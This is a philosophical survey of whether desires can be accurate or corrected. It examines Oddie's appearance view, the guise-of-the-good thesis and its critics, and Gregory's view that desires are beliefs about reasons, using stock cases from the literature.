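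In a review of *Evaluative Perception* (Bergqvist and Cowan, 2018), N. Athanassoulis describes how Oddie uses this idea in his chapter. On this account, states of being, rather than states of affairs, are what primarily have value. People form attachments and have a limited capacity to care, so each way of being already includes a point of view.

This allows Erin and Tammy to rank every property in the same order. Both could agree that it is excellent to save, by one's own work, a wetland one has known since childhood, even though only Erin is in a position to do it. Oddie supports such rankings with the theory that value is richness, or unified complexity. He suggests that playing Bach's Goldberg Variations well is better than paying someone else to play them, because the player has a closer connection to the music.

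If the objects of desire are properties, convergence no longer guarantees harmony. Ruth and Sam may want the same thing, that one's own child should get the morphine, and be in conflict because of it. The same is true of the skiers, and of the two men in the *Gorgias* who each want what is best for himself. Agents whose corrected desires are identical might therefore compete as much as agents who want different things.

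Oddie considers a troubling case in which an asteroid will destroy one of two inhabited planets, either yours or a slightly more valuable one. It is fitting for you to prefer surviving with your family to dying with them, and also fitting to prefer the outcome that leaves the better world, but you can't have both. Oddie replies that almost every theory of value allows such conflicts, and that it doesn't seem irrational to prefer an enormous gain close to home over a tiny gain for the world. That is plausible for the asteroid, but harder cases need some rule for weighing the two kinds of value. Suppose a more competent stranger offers to take over Erin's campaign. If saving the wetland oneself is the better property to have, she may have reason to refuse, even though the egrets would be safer with the stranger.

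### Is partiality an illusion?

In *The guise of the good and the problem of partiality*, Hazlett (2018) observes that people's partial attitudes, such as their special concern for themselves, don't correspond to what is absolutely good. After criticising three other solutions, he proposes that these attitudes are a kind of illusion, a conclusion that Oddie tries to avoid.

If that is right, relief for Ruth's daughter seems better to Ruth than relief for Sam's son, and this appearance is inaccurate. Like the Müller-Lyer illusion, it may also be impossible to remove. If both parents could correct their desires completely, they would become indifferent about which child got the drug. Treating the appearance as an illusion therefore restores convergence in principle, though perhaps only for agents quite unlike human parents.

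Many people will feel that a parent would be worse for correcting this illusion. This objection is not decisive, because an inaccurate attitude can be good to have, as in the demon case. But Oddie can explain more directly why Ruth's preference doesn't seem to be a mistake.

Hazlett has since defended the wider claim that desires can be accurate or inaccurate. Gregory (2026), reviewing Hazlett's 2024 book *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism*, reports that Hazlett also offers some kind of solution to the problem nihilism would pose.

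Other realists give up the assumption that all value is the same for everyone. Kirwin (2023), in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, reports that many philosophers hold a hybrid position, on which some value depends on a person's own attitudes. A hybrid realist might say that cruelty is bad whatever anyone thinks of it, but that coffee ice cream is good only for those who like it. Two people with different tastes could then both be right. But desires of this kind can't be mistaken, because they help to make their objects good.

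### Could value change a desire?

Experience of value corrects a desire only if the thing's value, or lack of it, helps explain why the desire changes. Oddie's claim that values have effects would make this possible, but it requires goodness to be a property that can cause things.

Oddie proposes a test called convexity for whether a concept picks out a real property. All possible cases are arranged so that similar ones lie close together. A concept passes if, whenever it applies to two cases, it also applies to every case on the line between them. "Red or green" fails because yellow lies between red and green. Chappell objects that the test is much too easy to pass, since for almost any concept there are two cases so alike that it applies to everything in between.

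This objection works if one such pair is enough, but not if the concept has to pass for every pair, because "red or green" then still fails. Under that stricter requirement, though, it is less clear that goodness passes, because good things are so varied. A kind act and a string quartet can both be good, and it is hard to say what lies between them, let alone whether it is good.

Even if goodness is a real property, it may seem to have no effect on what we want. Suppose Daniel moves to the village, his neighbours bring him soup when he is ill, and he comes to want this life more than ever. The soup, the company and the state of his brain seem to explain the change without value. Oddie borrows an answer from Stephen Yablo's work on how thoughts can cause actions. A pigeon that pecks at anything red will peck at a scarlet card. Being scarlet is one way of being red, so the two aren't rival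 explanations, and the redness explains the pecking, since the bird would have pecked at a crimson card too. Similarly, having kind neighbours may be one way for Daniel's life to be good, so its goodness could still explain why he wants it.

On this model, it matters what else would have changed his desire. If Daniel would have grown just as attached to any village where people flattered him, flattery rather than goodness explains his attachment. If he would have grown attached to a life that was good in quite different ways, and cooled towards one that was equally flattering but empty, it is more plausible that he is responding to value. A Humean will probably say that he is responding to pleasure or companionship, which he already wanted.

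Another obstacle arises when the desired thing doesn't exist yet. McCormack points out that perception typically represents a person's actual surroundings, while desire typically doesn't. Until Daniel moves, his new life in the village doesn't exist, so its goodness can't affect him. James Lenman, whose chapter Athanassoulis also describes, makes a similar point about the desire to go for a walk later. Oddie's move to properties may help a little. Daniel lived in the village as a boy, so he has already experienced roughly the kind of life he wants, and its goodness could have helped to produce his desire. But nobody has experienced fame after death.

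Value could act on Daniel most directly after he has moved. But if people want only what they lack, he may seem to have no desire left by then for it to correct. Oddie replies that to want something, in the broadest sense, is to prefer having it to not having it. Daniel will stop hoping to move once he does, but he can still prefer the village to anywhere else. He is disappointed if he loses that preference after moving.

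## Wanting what seems bad or worthless: the cases since 1975 and Tenenbaum's answer of 2007

If Oddie is right, every desire is some evidence that its object is good. But people sometimes want things that appal them, or that they consider pointless. Kirwin (2023) explains in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action* that critics object to the thesis because, although it gives a neat picture of human action, people also act from malice, hatred, despair and apathy. If some desires don't present their objects as good, they cannot be wrong about whether those objects are good.

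### The squash player and the tired mother

In a 1975 paper, Gary Watson described a squash player who is losing and feels an urge to smash his opponent with the racket. In another of his examples, an exhausted mother is bathing a baby who won't stop crying, and for a moment she wants to drown him. Neither believes that what they want would be good.

Someone who thinks that desires are beliefs could say that the mother believes it would be good to have some quiet, but not by drowning the baby. In *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good* (2008), Hawkins objects that this changes what the mother wants. The mother is tempted to drown the baby, and a belief that quiet would be good doesn't account for that temptation.

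The appearance view handles these cases better. Drowning the baby seems good to the mother for a moment, although she never believes that it is, just as the Müller-Lyer lines look unequal even to someone who knows they are equal. Tenenbaum suggests treating the squash player the same way. A defender can then describe both cases without saying that anyone contradicts themselves, but this doesn't show that the description is right. A Humean can say that anger and exhaustion simply push people towards acts in which they see nothing good. The mother's desire would then be dreadful but not inaccurate, whereas on the appearance view it is inaccurate and she knows it.

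### Seeing the good and staying in bed

In *Desiring the Bad* (1979), Michael Stocker drew attention to people who judge that something is good but have no inclination to pursue it, a condition traditionally called accidie. Suppose a depressed man believes that it would be good to visit his brother, who lives nearby and would be delighted to see him. He stays in bed and doesn't feel torn about it.

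The man is no counterexample to Aquinas's formula, because even if whatever people want seems good to them, it doesn't follow that they want whatever seems good. He is more of a problem for Oddie and Tenenbaum, who identify desires with appearances of the good and so have to say that a person wants whatever appears good to her. They can answer that the man believes the visit would be good but that it no longer appears good to him, just as Johnston's lecturer still believed in a course that had stopped appealing to him. That seems true of many depressed people. But a critic may insist that the visit could still seem good to someone who felt no pull towards it, and Oddie and Tenenbaum would then have to deny that such a person is possible.

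If their answer is right, a person can come to believe, correctly, that something is good without coming to want it. Someone might convince the depressed man that exercise would be good for him, and he would still not want to exercise.

### Pears, Satan and broken crockery

People who want something because it is bad are harder to explain on the appearance view. Augustine, who stole some pears as a boy, says in a passage of the *Confessions* that Tenenbaum quotes, "I had no motive for my wickedness except wickedness itself". The squash player would like to hit his opponent even though it is wrong, whereas Augustine apparently wouldn't have wanted the pears if taking them had been allowed.

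David Velleman made this kind of case central in *The Guise of the Good* (1992), where he complains that the person philosophers of action usually describe is "a square". Anscombe had made sense of Milton's Satan by finding a good he was after, the liberty of a will that refuses to submit. Velleman replies that this turns him into "a rather sappy Satan", who rejects the good only because he loves liberty and glory. In Velleman's view, the real Satan wants what he correctly judges to be evil.

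Velleman also imagines himself in despair after a terrible disappointment. He stays at home with the shades drawn and smashes some crockery because smashing it seems utterly worthless. He isn't trying to feel better, which would strike him as ludicrous. If smashing crockery seemed good, even just for somebody in his condition, he would make a point of not doing it. Fremstedal (2023) notes that Velleman and others treat despair as almost a paradigm of diabolic evil, meaning the pursuit of the bad as such.

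Some defenders still look for a good in such cases. Taliaferro and Knuths (2023), in *How Sinful Is Sin?*, defend the view that people do what seems good to them, or at least the least bad option. Perhaps every alternative seems false to the man in despair, and breaking plates seems the least false. Velleman would answer that a man who still compares his options hasn't despaired.

Joseph Raz concedes more. According to Orsi's survey of the debate, he thinks Satan has deliberately turned values upside down and then acts because contrariness attracts him. On Raz's view, we can understand this, but it isn't acting for a reason. David Sussman thinks perverse people do act for reasons, but in a way that damages their capacity to act at all. By refusing to justify themselves, they cut themselves off from the dealings with other people that sustain that capacity. Setiya asks whether a community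 of perverse people couldn't thrive.

A defender of the appearance view can give a simpler reply. Velleman's man may be right that he thinks breaking plates is worthless, but it might still appeal to him. He resolved to avoid anything that seems good, and he could fail to keep that resolution without noticing. This is probably the best reply, but it relies on an appearance that the man sincerely denies having, and the main evidence for that appearance is that he broke the plates.

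### Creatures without the concept of good

Velleman also objected that infants want things long before they understand that some things are worth wanting. He can't see how adults could teach them this except by disciplining desires they already have.

Tenenbaum's answer is the view Boswell attributed to Stampe, that goodness belongs to the attitude of desiring and not to what the desire is about. A child can believe that it is raining without having the concept of truth. In the same way, he thinks, a dog without the concept of good takes its dinner as good simply by wanting it. An example in Orsi's survey supports the parallel. "I want to use eye drops, but there is nothing good about using them" sounds paradoxical, rather like "I believe it is raining, but it isn't."

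Setiya, who reviewed Tenenbaum's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews in 2007, finds it puzzling that a creature could conceive of something as good without representing it as good. The paradoxical sentences don't remove the puzzle, because only someone with the concept of good can utter them. Boswell's objection that such a desire leaves out what is supposed to be good about its object also applies to Tenenbaum.

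Hawkins puts a simpler kind of value into the content of the desire. She starts from experiments in which infants looked surprised when one solid object appeared to pass through another. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that these infants don't yet have the concept of a physical object, because they can't reflect on whether their expectations are correct, but that they have a more primitive capacity from which the concept grows. Hawkins supposes that something similar happens with feeling, and that at some age a toddler begins to experience her own response to a thing, such as grabbing it, as making sense or fitting the thing. Hawkins calls these experiences evaluative impressions and suggests that adult desires still consist of them. The experiments on objects don't test this hypothesis, but it would explain how a toddler's desire could present something as good before she could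 think that it was.

### Velleman on what desire aims at

Tenenbaum admits that cases like these lead to a stand-off, because each side can usually redescribe the other's examples. Velleman also has a general argument, which starts from a question about belief.

Someone who believes there is a burglar downstairs treats it as true that there is one. But people also treat things as true when they assume them for the sake of argument or fantasise about them. Velleman argues that belief differs in how people regulate it. They believe something when the evidence indicates it, and stop when the evidence turns against it. They keep up an assumption as long as it helps the discussion, and a fantasy as long as it is exciting. So belief, unlike fantasy, aims at truth, which is why a belief can support other beliefs and a fantasy can't support anything.

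Velleman then distinguishes desire from wishing and hoping. All three treat something as to be made true. A person can wish she had been born in another century, and she can hope for something she thinks has already happened. But she can desire only what seems possible and hasn't yet come about. Velleman infers that desire aims at the attainable. He finds no comparable sign that people regulate their desires to fit what is really worth bringing about, and he concludes that a desire has as much power to justify an action as a fantasy, "that is, none at all".

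He adapts Anscombe's shopping list. A list headed "Things to buy" may record what a household needs, or someone may have written it to make a lottery ticket more exciting. The first list can contain mistakes, but putting a yacht on the second is not a mistake.

Perverse desires then serve as further evidence. Nobody can believe "I am five inches taller than I really am", because anyone who understands the proposition can see that it is false. If desire aimed at the good as belief aims at truth, nobody could want a thing under the description "worthless", but Velleman thinks people often do.

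If he is right, a desire for something worthless is no more mistaken than a daydream, and there is nothing in it to correct. But the fact that people desire only what seems attainable doesn't rule out a second aim for desire, just as a hunter who shoots only at what is within range can still care what he hits. People may also regulate their desires by worth. The sisters who found fame hollow, for example, stopped wanting it. A Humean will say that they had wanted fame for the sake of something else, but would need to show that this was so.

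The comparison with belief also doesn't fully apply to appearances. Nobody uses evidence to regulate whether a stick looks bent, and an appearance can present something the person knows to be impossible, such as the endlessly climbing staircase in Escher's drawing. So perhaps a thing can look good to someone who describes it as worthless. Velleman could reply that a daydream isn't inaccurate when it fails to match the world, since it never purported to match it. Defenders of the appearance view therefore still need a reason to class desiring with seeing rather than with imagining.

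### False or trivial?

In the 1990s, Velleman and Peter Railton asked what "good" means in the thesis. If it means something definite, such as pleasure or knowledge, the thesis is false, because people obviously pursue other things. If it just means "whatever people pursue", the thesis is true but trivial, as Hobbes's version seems to be.

Philip Clark thinks there is a position between the two. He argues that everyone who reasons about what to do may have to aim at a good life, even though "a good life" doesn't simply mean whatever such people aim at. The comparison with truth also helps the defender. The claim that inquiry aims at truth doesn't specify which things are true, but it does imply, for example, that an inquirer who notices that two of her beliefs contradict each other has something to sort out. A formal idea of the good might likewise constrain how people reason without specifying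 what they should want.

In 1996 Velleman proposed a different aim for action, conscious control of one's own behaviour. This aim is supposed to distinguish someone who deliberately catches a falling cup from someone whose hand shoots out by reflex. Clark objects that a person can be in perfect control while acting for terrible reasons, so if action aimed only at control, it would be unclear why acting for such reasons is open to criticism.

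### The father who runs

Setiya argues against the thesis without relying on strange states of mind. In his example, a father runs out of a burning house without warning his family. The father might say that the danger is his reason for running, but that he can't justify running at all.

Setiya's argument begins with two statements about the father that could both be true:

1. He is running because he is in danger.
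2. The danger gives him no reason to think that running is good in any way.

Defenders of the guise of the good agree that statements of this form are compatible, since they think people often act for the sake of things that aren't in fact good. Setiya asks why, in that case, the father couldn't believe both statements about himself while he runs. He would then be acting for a reason without thinking that it showed anything good in what he was doing.

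Tenenbaum answers that two statements can both be true even if the person they concern could not believe both. G. E. Moore's example was "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining." It can be raining while Ann doesn't believe it, and anyone but Ann can sensibly say so. So Setiya can't infer that the father could think something from the fact that it could be true of him.

The reply blocks that step, but it doesn't show that the father's thought is like Moore's sentence, and what he says doesn't sound absurd. The example has a different problem. The father says that the danger doesn't justify leaving his family, but he could say this and still see something good in staying alive. He would be a counterexample only if he saw nothing good in getting out, not even his own survival. It would then be hard to hear "because I'm in danger" as his reason for running, and easier to hear it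 as a description of panic.

### Bernard Williams's extra step

Bernard Williams made a simpler complaint in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He wrote that "an extra step is taken" when someone goes from saying she wants something to saying it is good. The remark received little attention until Orsi, in *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, drew several arguments from it.

Williams thought that calling a thing good brings in a point of view from which more than one person could acknowledge it as good. A football supporter wants his team to win, but he needn't suppose that anybody else should see their winning as good. A defender of the guise of the good may reply that the supporter thinks it would be good *for him*. Williams answered that thinking this involves a view of his longer-term interests, and that many wants are too immediate to involve such a view.

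Orsi finds another argument in Williams's remark that someone might put all the value in her life into one desire. Suppose a woman thinks that the only thing of value in her life is a celibate, spiritual existence, but she still feels sexual desire. If wanting sex meant putting some value on it, she couldn't have put all the value into her desire for the spiritual life. A defender of the appearance view will say that sex merely seems good to her, while she judges that only the spiritual life is worth having. Orsi rejects this because she would then have two conflicting evaluations, and so still wouldn't have put all the value into one desire.

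This seems too quick. Someone who knows the Müller-Lyer illusion isn't in two minds about the length of the lines, and the woman needn't be in two minds about value either. The argument about the football supporter is more troublesome because, as Orsi points out, it is directed at the word "good" rather than "think". If the team's winning merely *seems* good to him, it must still seem good in some sense, and both ordinary senses appear too strong. A defender could invent weaker ones, such as good for this supporter but not for anyone exactly like him, or good only here and now. Orsi considers these ad hoc.

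They would also make desires harder to correct. If "good" involves a point of view that others can share, the supporter can learn from other people that what he wants isn't good, and they may come to agree. But then it is doubtful that every desire presents its object as good. Taking "good" to mean only good for me at this moment removes that doubt, but it also removes most of the ways a desire could be wrong.

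### The good as a formal end

Tenenbaum (2007), in *Appearances of the Good*, defends a strong version of the old formula: people desire all and only the things they conceive to be good. He calls the good the formal end of practical inquiry, as truth is the formal end of theoretical inquiry. A formal end is "the end one must ascribe to an agent" insofar as she is engaged in a certain activity (quoted in Orsi's survey). For example, a woman may study earthquakes for money or fame, but she isn't studying them unless she is trying to find out something true about them. Tenenbaum thinks that anyone deciding what to do is likewise trying to do something good, whatever she takes that to be. "Good" here means something like "to be done".

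On Tenenbaum's account, a desire is an appearance of the good from a particular evaluative perspective, which it shares with other desires that fit with it. When the squash player sees things from the perspective of his wounded pride, hitting his opponent appears good, and perhaps throwing the racket at the wall does too. But hitting his opponent appears appalling from his perspective as a friend or a sportsman. He can reflect on what appears good from his various perspectives and form a general conception of the good, which need not include everything that appeared good from one of them.

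Deciding what to do takes a further judgement, which Tenenbaum identifies with the person's intention. Desires are related to intentions as appearances are to beliefs, so a man can want to hit his opponent and still refuse to judge that hitting him is the thing to do.

### One more glass of wine

If to intend something is already to judge it good, it may seem that nobody could act against her own better judgement. Davidson faced the same difficulty, and Tenenbaum builds on his solution.

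Suppose Clare has a driving test at eight in the morning, and at eleven at night a friend offers her another glass of wine. Having it appears good to her as a guest among friends, but going home appears good to her as someone who has failed the test twice. She considers both and concludes that, given everything that matters tonight, it would be better to go home. Davidson calls this an all-things-considered judgement. It is conditional because Clare is judging what is better *given* certain considerations.

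To act, Clare also needs what Davidson calls an all-out judgement, one with no "given" in it, that this is the thing to do. A fully rational person would move from "given everything, going home is better" to "going home is better", and go. Clare instead judges all-out in favour of the wine, and holds out her glass. She doesn't contradict herself, because one judgement is conditional and the other isn't. But she is irrational, because her all-out judgement ought to follow the one in which she took everything into account. As Tenenbaum puts it in *Appearances of the Good*, an imperfectly rational agent can form an intention at odds with her general conception of the good.

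This explains how weakness of will is possible, but not why anyone would make so obvious a mistake. Tenenbaum takes his explanation from Descartes. A student who works through a proof in geometry sees why the theorem must be true. A week later she remembers only that the proof was sound. She still knows that there is sufficient reason to believe the theorem, but she no longer grasps that reason, and a diagram that seems to refute the theorem may make her doubt it. Tenenbaum calls her first state direct cognition and her later state oblique cognition.

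Clare is in the student's later state. At eleven at night she merely knows that she has good reasons to go home, while the wine and the conversation are in front of her. Her all-out judgement follows what she can see. In his review, Setiya finds this illuminating and agrees that pointing to weak-willed, depressed or perverse people is not enough to refute Tenenbaum.

Setiya is less persuaded by Tenenbaum's claim that an intention is a judgement of the good but not a belief about it. Tenenbaum argues that to believe a thing good is to believe that one *ought* to hold it good, and that a person can believe this without holding it good. Setiya replies that if "p" is always equivalent to "one ought to believe that p", the same reasoning would prove that believing something is different from believing it.

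Setiya also doubts Tenenbaum's main argument for his overall view, that we can make sense of actions only as attempts to do something good. Tenenbaum admits that we can understand why something appears good to a person without finding a further good that she pursues in having it appear so. Setiya asks why we can't make sense of actions in the same way.

### A standard without content

On the morning of her test, Clare can criticise what she did because she meant to do what was good and failed by her own conception of it. She can also dismiss her desire for the wine as a misleading appearance, though on Tenenbaum's view, as on Oddie's, the desire may persist after this correction. Tenenbaum's account most directly explains how reasoning can correct a person's conception of the good and, through it, her intentions.

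It offers much less to anyone who hopes that corrected desires would converge. Truth, as a formal end, doesn't tell inquirers what to believe either, yet they often come to agree, largely because they are investigating the same world and get the same evidence from it. On Tenenbaum's account, as Setiya describes it, a person's conception of the good is correct if she has formed it by sound practical inference from what appears good to her in her desires. Two people who start with different desires might therefore end up with different conceptions without either having made a mistake.

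Tenenbaum accepts that different conceptions of the good can be equally correct. Some inferences are merely permissive: they allow a conclusion without requiring it. A man who loves both music and mountains may be free to conclude that a life of climbing is the good one for him, or that it is not. Tenenbaum calls goods that belong only to some correct conceptions personal goods, and goods that belong to all of them impersonal goods. He even allows a desire to help make its object good. Coffee ice cream might appear good to someone on the condition that it keeps appearing good to her, and then her liking it is part of what is good about it.

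How far corrected people would agree therefore depends on how much of the good is impersonal. Tenenbaum's illustration comes from Kant. Suppose that the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme principle of morality, forbids killing one person to deter someone else from killing two. Tenenbaum suggests that the impersonal good consists in what a person whose ends conformed to the imperative would conceive as good. She wouldn't regard the killing as something to be done, so she gives up no impersonal good by refusing, even though she may seem to settle for a worse outcome.

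If Kant was right about morality, everyone who reasons correctly must accept this much, but that follows from Kant's principle and not from the claim that desires aim at the good. Someone who accepts the formal end and rejects Kant can criticise people for being confused, hasty or weak-willed, but cannot name any particular good that they must all recognise. Such criticism might not apply to a man who wanted above all to inspire fear and had thought it through carefully.

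Setiya adds that an opponent of the guise of the good could also accept such a standard. A desire might be defective whenever its object is bad, even if it doesn't present that object as good, much as Baker's orders could be bad without being inaccurate.

### Narrower theses

Some philosophers respond to the counterexamples by making a weaker claim. Raz holds that people do what they intend to do because they see something good in it. This claim is about intended actions, so Satan can still desire evil without seeing any good in it. Raz also allows degrees of intention. A woman who smashes dishes in a rage hasn't chosen this as a way of expressing her anger, but she could have, so her action isn't a mere compulsion. The restriction avoids most of the difficult cases, but it has a serious drawback for anyone who wants to correct final desires. On Raz's view, the belief that there is some good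 in an action is part of the intention, and the desires behind it could be just as Hume described them.

Others treat the thesis as a generalisation that tolerates exceptions, like "birds lay eggs", which is true although many birds never do. In his survey, Orsi points out that when a seagull lays no eggs, its genes or surroundings explain why, but rational agents as such have no genes or habitat that could explain what went wrong with Satan. Setiya suggests that the generalisation might hold specifically of human beings, but then it has the same status as "humans build shelters". Either way, the thesis no longer covers every desire, so to show that a particular desire was inaccurate, one would first have to show that it wasn't an exception.

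Hawkins's thesis is also narrower, because she counts as desires only states that people simply find themselves in. Her example is Frances, a young badger in a children's book, who likes her lunch to "come out even". If her sandwich takes twelve bites, she eats the pickle and the chocolate bar in twelve bites each and drinks her milk in twelve sips. Frances doesn't believe that this has any worth, so Velleman is right that she isn't earnestly pursuing value. But the ritual appeals to her, and Hawkins thinks it natural to say that Frances sees something good in it. Hawkins leaves open whether thirst and passing whims work in the same way. She adds that desires of this kind generally don't respond to reasons as other attitudes do. The desires that can be inaccurate on her theory are therefore the ones that argument is least likely to change.

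Yao (2019), in *The Undesirable & the Adesirable*, thinks that defenders can't both keep the thesis purely formal and use it to explain why Anscombe's man with the saucer of mud is so baffling. If the thesis is purely formal, he can satisfy it by saying that having a saucer of mud is good in itself, and we understand him no better than before. To separate desires we can understand from those we can't, the thesis has to limit what people can see as good.

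Yao accepts that there are limits but argues that goodness doesn't set them. "Because it's so shiny!" is an intelligible answer to the question why someone wants a thing, although shininess needn't be good or even seem good to her. The answer is intelligible because human beings naturally find shiny things attractive. They aren't naturally attracted to drinking paint or rubbing their faces along the northeast sides of buildings. Yao calls these things adesirable, to distinguish them from undesirable things such as revenge, which people want all too easily.

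A defender can reply that being attracted to a thing is the same as its seeming good to us. Yao considers this the most plausible way to connect the two, but thinks it needs an argument. If we already believe, like Diotima in Plato's *Symposium*, that attraction leads by stages to the Good itself, we can easily suppose that whatever attracts us seems good. Without such a theory, a person drawn to charming company may be responding only to its charm.

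Charm is Yao's best example, because people can get better at recognising it. Someone may at first mistake flattery or good looks for charm, and later learn to notice an easy manner and a gift for the right anecdote. Her attraction has become more discerning, and she can see that it was misdirected before. So desires might be accurate or inaccurate, and improve with experience, even if they have nothing to do with the good.

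A Humean might say that only her beliefs about who is charming have changed, and that she wanted charming company all along, just as Hume's man still wanted delicious fruit. Even if Yao is right that the attraction itself has been refined, the standard for judging it is limited to charm. If the woman falls for a swindler who really is charming, her desire is accurate by that standard, even after he steals her money.

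## Whether reasoning can change a desire: Gregory and his critics since 2013

In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* (2017), Gregory describes Sally, who knows that smoking is expensive and unhealthy but smokes anyway. Suppose her doctor goes through the risks with her and she concludes that she should stop, but the next morning she craves a cigarette as badly as ever. Reasoning has changed her opinion of smoking, but apparently not her desire to smoke.

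The appearance view fits Sally's case well, because the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them. But reasoning can change other desires. A traveller who wants to catch the 8:15 stops wanting to when she works out that it doesn't go to her station, whereas no calculation makes the lines look equal. Desire-as-belief fits the traveller's case well, since people normally give up a belief when they accept that the evidence is against it, but it has trouble explaining Sally's.

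The risks Sally has learned about are reasons against smoking, but they don't show that she gets no pleasure from it. If the pleasure is real, her desire may be accurate even though she would be foolish to act on it. She would have found a mistake in the desire itself if she had realised that cigarettes stopped giving her any pleasure years ago.

### Three arguments against the appearance view

Gregory's case against the appearance view in *Why do Desires Rationalize Actions?* begins with desires that people form by deliberating. If you ask a friend whether she wants to visit Tonga this summer, she may need to look into it and think for some time before she can answer. Gregory admits that philosophers might dispute whether deliberation changes final desires, but he thinks nobody can deny that it changes instrumental ones. People combine what they want with their beliefs about how to get it,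 and so come to want the means. But they can't reason their way to a new appearance like this, and a red wall will still look red however long they think about it.

A defender might reply that beliefs can affect appearances. For example, the vines may look more like snakes to someone who hears that there are snakes nearby. Gregory considers the evidence for such effects far from decisive. He adds that hearing that there are *no* snakes nearby might have the same effect, because the mere mention of snakes puts people on edge. If so, the change in how the vines look is not an inference from what the person was told.

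Gregory also argues that desires can be irrational, while appearances can only be inaccurate. Suppose a philosopher would rather go to a conference by train than by plane, because trains are better for the environment. She would rather fly than stay at home, because the conference is worth a short journey. But she would rather stay at home than take the train, because it isn't worth a long one. Whichever option she picks, she prefers another, and this seems irrational. Yet it isn't irrational to see Escher's staircase, on which each step looks higher than the last all the way round. It also seems irrational to want something without wanting what one knows to be the means to it. But if something looks good to someone and the means to it doesn't, she isn't being irrational.

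The remaining argument concerns Stampe's claim that it is rational for Evita to climb because climbing seems good to her. Gregory points out that when a wall looks red, it is rational to *believe* that it is red. By the same reasoning, wanting to see a film should make it rational to believe that the film is good. But wanting to see a film is a poor reason to think it is good. Oddie would say that the desire is at least some evidence, but he would still have to explain why it is rational to go and see the film.

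Suppose you have measured the Müller-Lyer lines and found them equal, and somebody offers you a bet that pays out if one is longer. Taking the bet because one line looks longer would be irrational, since only what you believe about their length matters. Gregory infers that when one option merely seems better than another, that doesn't settle what it is rational to do, which depends on whether the person accepts the appearance. A defender could reply that appearances at least make an action intelligible, but Gregory doubts even that unless the person half believes what she sees. He adds that an action can be intelligible without being rational, for example if it results from a familiar human bias.

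Defenders of the appearance view might save it by applying it only to final desires and letting reasoning produce the rest. Gregory objects that a single theory of all desires would be better, and that cyclic preferences seem irrational even among final desires. He also notes that instrumental desires make actions rational too, as when someone works because she wants money. This last point is not very strong, since a defender can reply that wanting money makes work rational because of whatever the money is for.

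This restriction matters a great deal to whether final desires can be corrected. Hume already accepted that reasoning can change instrumental desires. Setting those desires aside removes the best evidence for Gregory's argument from inference and leaves only the claim he admits is controversial.

### Desire as a belief about reasons

Gregory's own view is that to want to do something just is to believe that one has a reason to do it. He means a normative reason, something that counts in favour of the action, though it need not be moral. Someone who wants to read Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation* believes that she has a reason to read it, perhaps that it will be fun. The stronger she takes the reason to be, the more she wants to read it. The strength of her desire is therefore not her degree of confidence that she has a reason, so Lewis's proof doesn't rule out the view.

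To explain why it is rational for Evita to climb, Gregory uses the enkratic principle that rationality requires people to do what they believe they ought to do. Because this principle isn't about goodness, it wouldn't explain why climbing is rational if Evita merely believed that climbing was good. But if wanting something most is believing that one ought to do it, then Evita, who most wants to climb, believes she ought to climb, and so rationality requires her to. Gregory prefers a version that comes in degrees, on which rationality favours an action to the extent that the person believes she has reason to do it. On this version, Evita would be less rational if she toured the brewery than if she climbed, but more rational than if she went to the café.

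Stating the view in terms of reasons rather than goodness also helps with some of the perverse cases. Satan only has to believe that there are reasons to do evil, rather than that evil is good, and Gregory finds it plausible that he believes this.

Direction of fit is no obstacle either, because Evita's desire involves two different propositions. It represents it as *true* that she has a reason to climb, and it disposes her to *make* it true that she climbs. The first proposition can be false, and evidence can count against it.

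If desires are beliefs, they should respond to evidence, including what other people say. Gregory gives an example involving two films. A trailer made *Conan the Barbarian* look thrilling, but reviewers and friends told him it was terrible, and he didn't much want to see it. *The King's Speech* looked excruciatingly dull, but everyone told him it was fantastic, and he made sacrifices to see it. In both cases his desire followed what he believed about the film rather than how it looked.

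A defender of the appearance view can say that the friends changed how good it seemed to go and see the film, even if the trailer looked the same. Gregory replies that testimony doesn't change how things look, and that if it did change appearances of value, it would no longer be clear how they differed from beliefs. This is a fair challenge to the appearance view, but a Humean can accept the whole story, since Gregory presumably already wanted to enjoy himself at the cinema. His friends only told him which film he would enjoy, just as Hume's man might learn that a fruit wasn't delicious.

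### Archer on conflicting desires and coins

Archer argued that desires resemble perceptions and not beliefs, because his partygoer can rationally want both to eat the cake and to refuse it. On his account, believing something commits a person to its truth, whereas perceiving or wanting something doesn't commit him to anything. Intentions are like beliefs in this respect, since it would be irrational for the partygoer to intend both.

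Gregory answers that, on his theory, the partygoer believes both that there is a reason to eat the cake and that there is a reason to refuse it, and both beliefs can be true. By contrast, when a stick looks bent but feels straight, at least one of the appearances must be wrong. Someone who wants beer and also wants to be healthy doesn't have to suppose that either desire is mistaken, because beer and health may both be worth having. In this respect, desires seem more like beliefs about reasons than like perceptions. Similarly, the fact that Sally wants both to smoke and to give up doesn't show that either desire is inaccurate.

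Archer had also argued that a coin toss can do whatever a desire does to make an action rational. Gregory considers a cook who tosses a coin to decide between lasagne and stroganoff. He thinks it is rational to follow the coin only because the cook already wants to make one dish or the other. Archer had anticipated this answer and argued that wanting one dish or the other shouldn't make it rational to cook lasagne, just as perceiving that it is either raining or snowing doesn't make it rational to believe that it is raining. Gregory replies that this objection works only against the appearance view. If the cook believes she has a reason to make one of the two dishes, making either is a way of acting on that reason.

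Archer's other example involves no such background desire. A man sitting under a tree sees that a small branch is about to fall. He has no wish to catch it or to let it drop, so he tosses a coin to decide, and catches the branch. Archer is right that this isn't irrational, but the example shows only that catching the branch was permissible. Ignoring the coin would have been equally permissible, whereas Evita's desire to climb does more than make climbing permissible.

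### Sally's craving on Gregory's view

Gregory thinks Sally wants to stop smoking. It would be incredible if she said, when asked, that she would rather carry on than stop. Her problem is that this desire doesn't motivate her enough. He compares desires to beer, which has the power to make people drunk but doesn't always do so. He would say the same of some people with depression. The man who stays in bed although he believes he should visit his brother does want to go, but his desire doesn't move him.

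To explain the craving as well, Gregory distinguishes the feeling of hunger from the desire to eat. Someone on a religious fast may feel hungry without wanting food, and people often want dessert when they are not hungry. Hunger comes over people, while the desire to eat depends on the reasons they see for eating. The restlessness Sally feels at eleven o'clock may likewise be a feeling, as hunger is, and not a desire.

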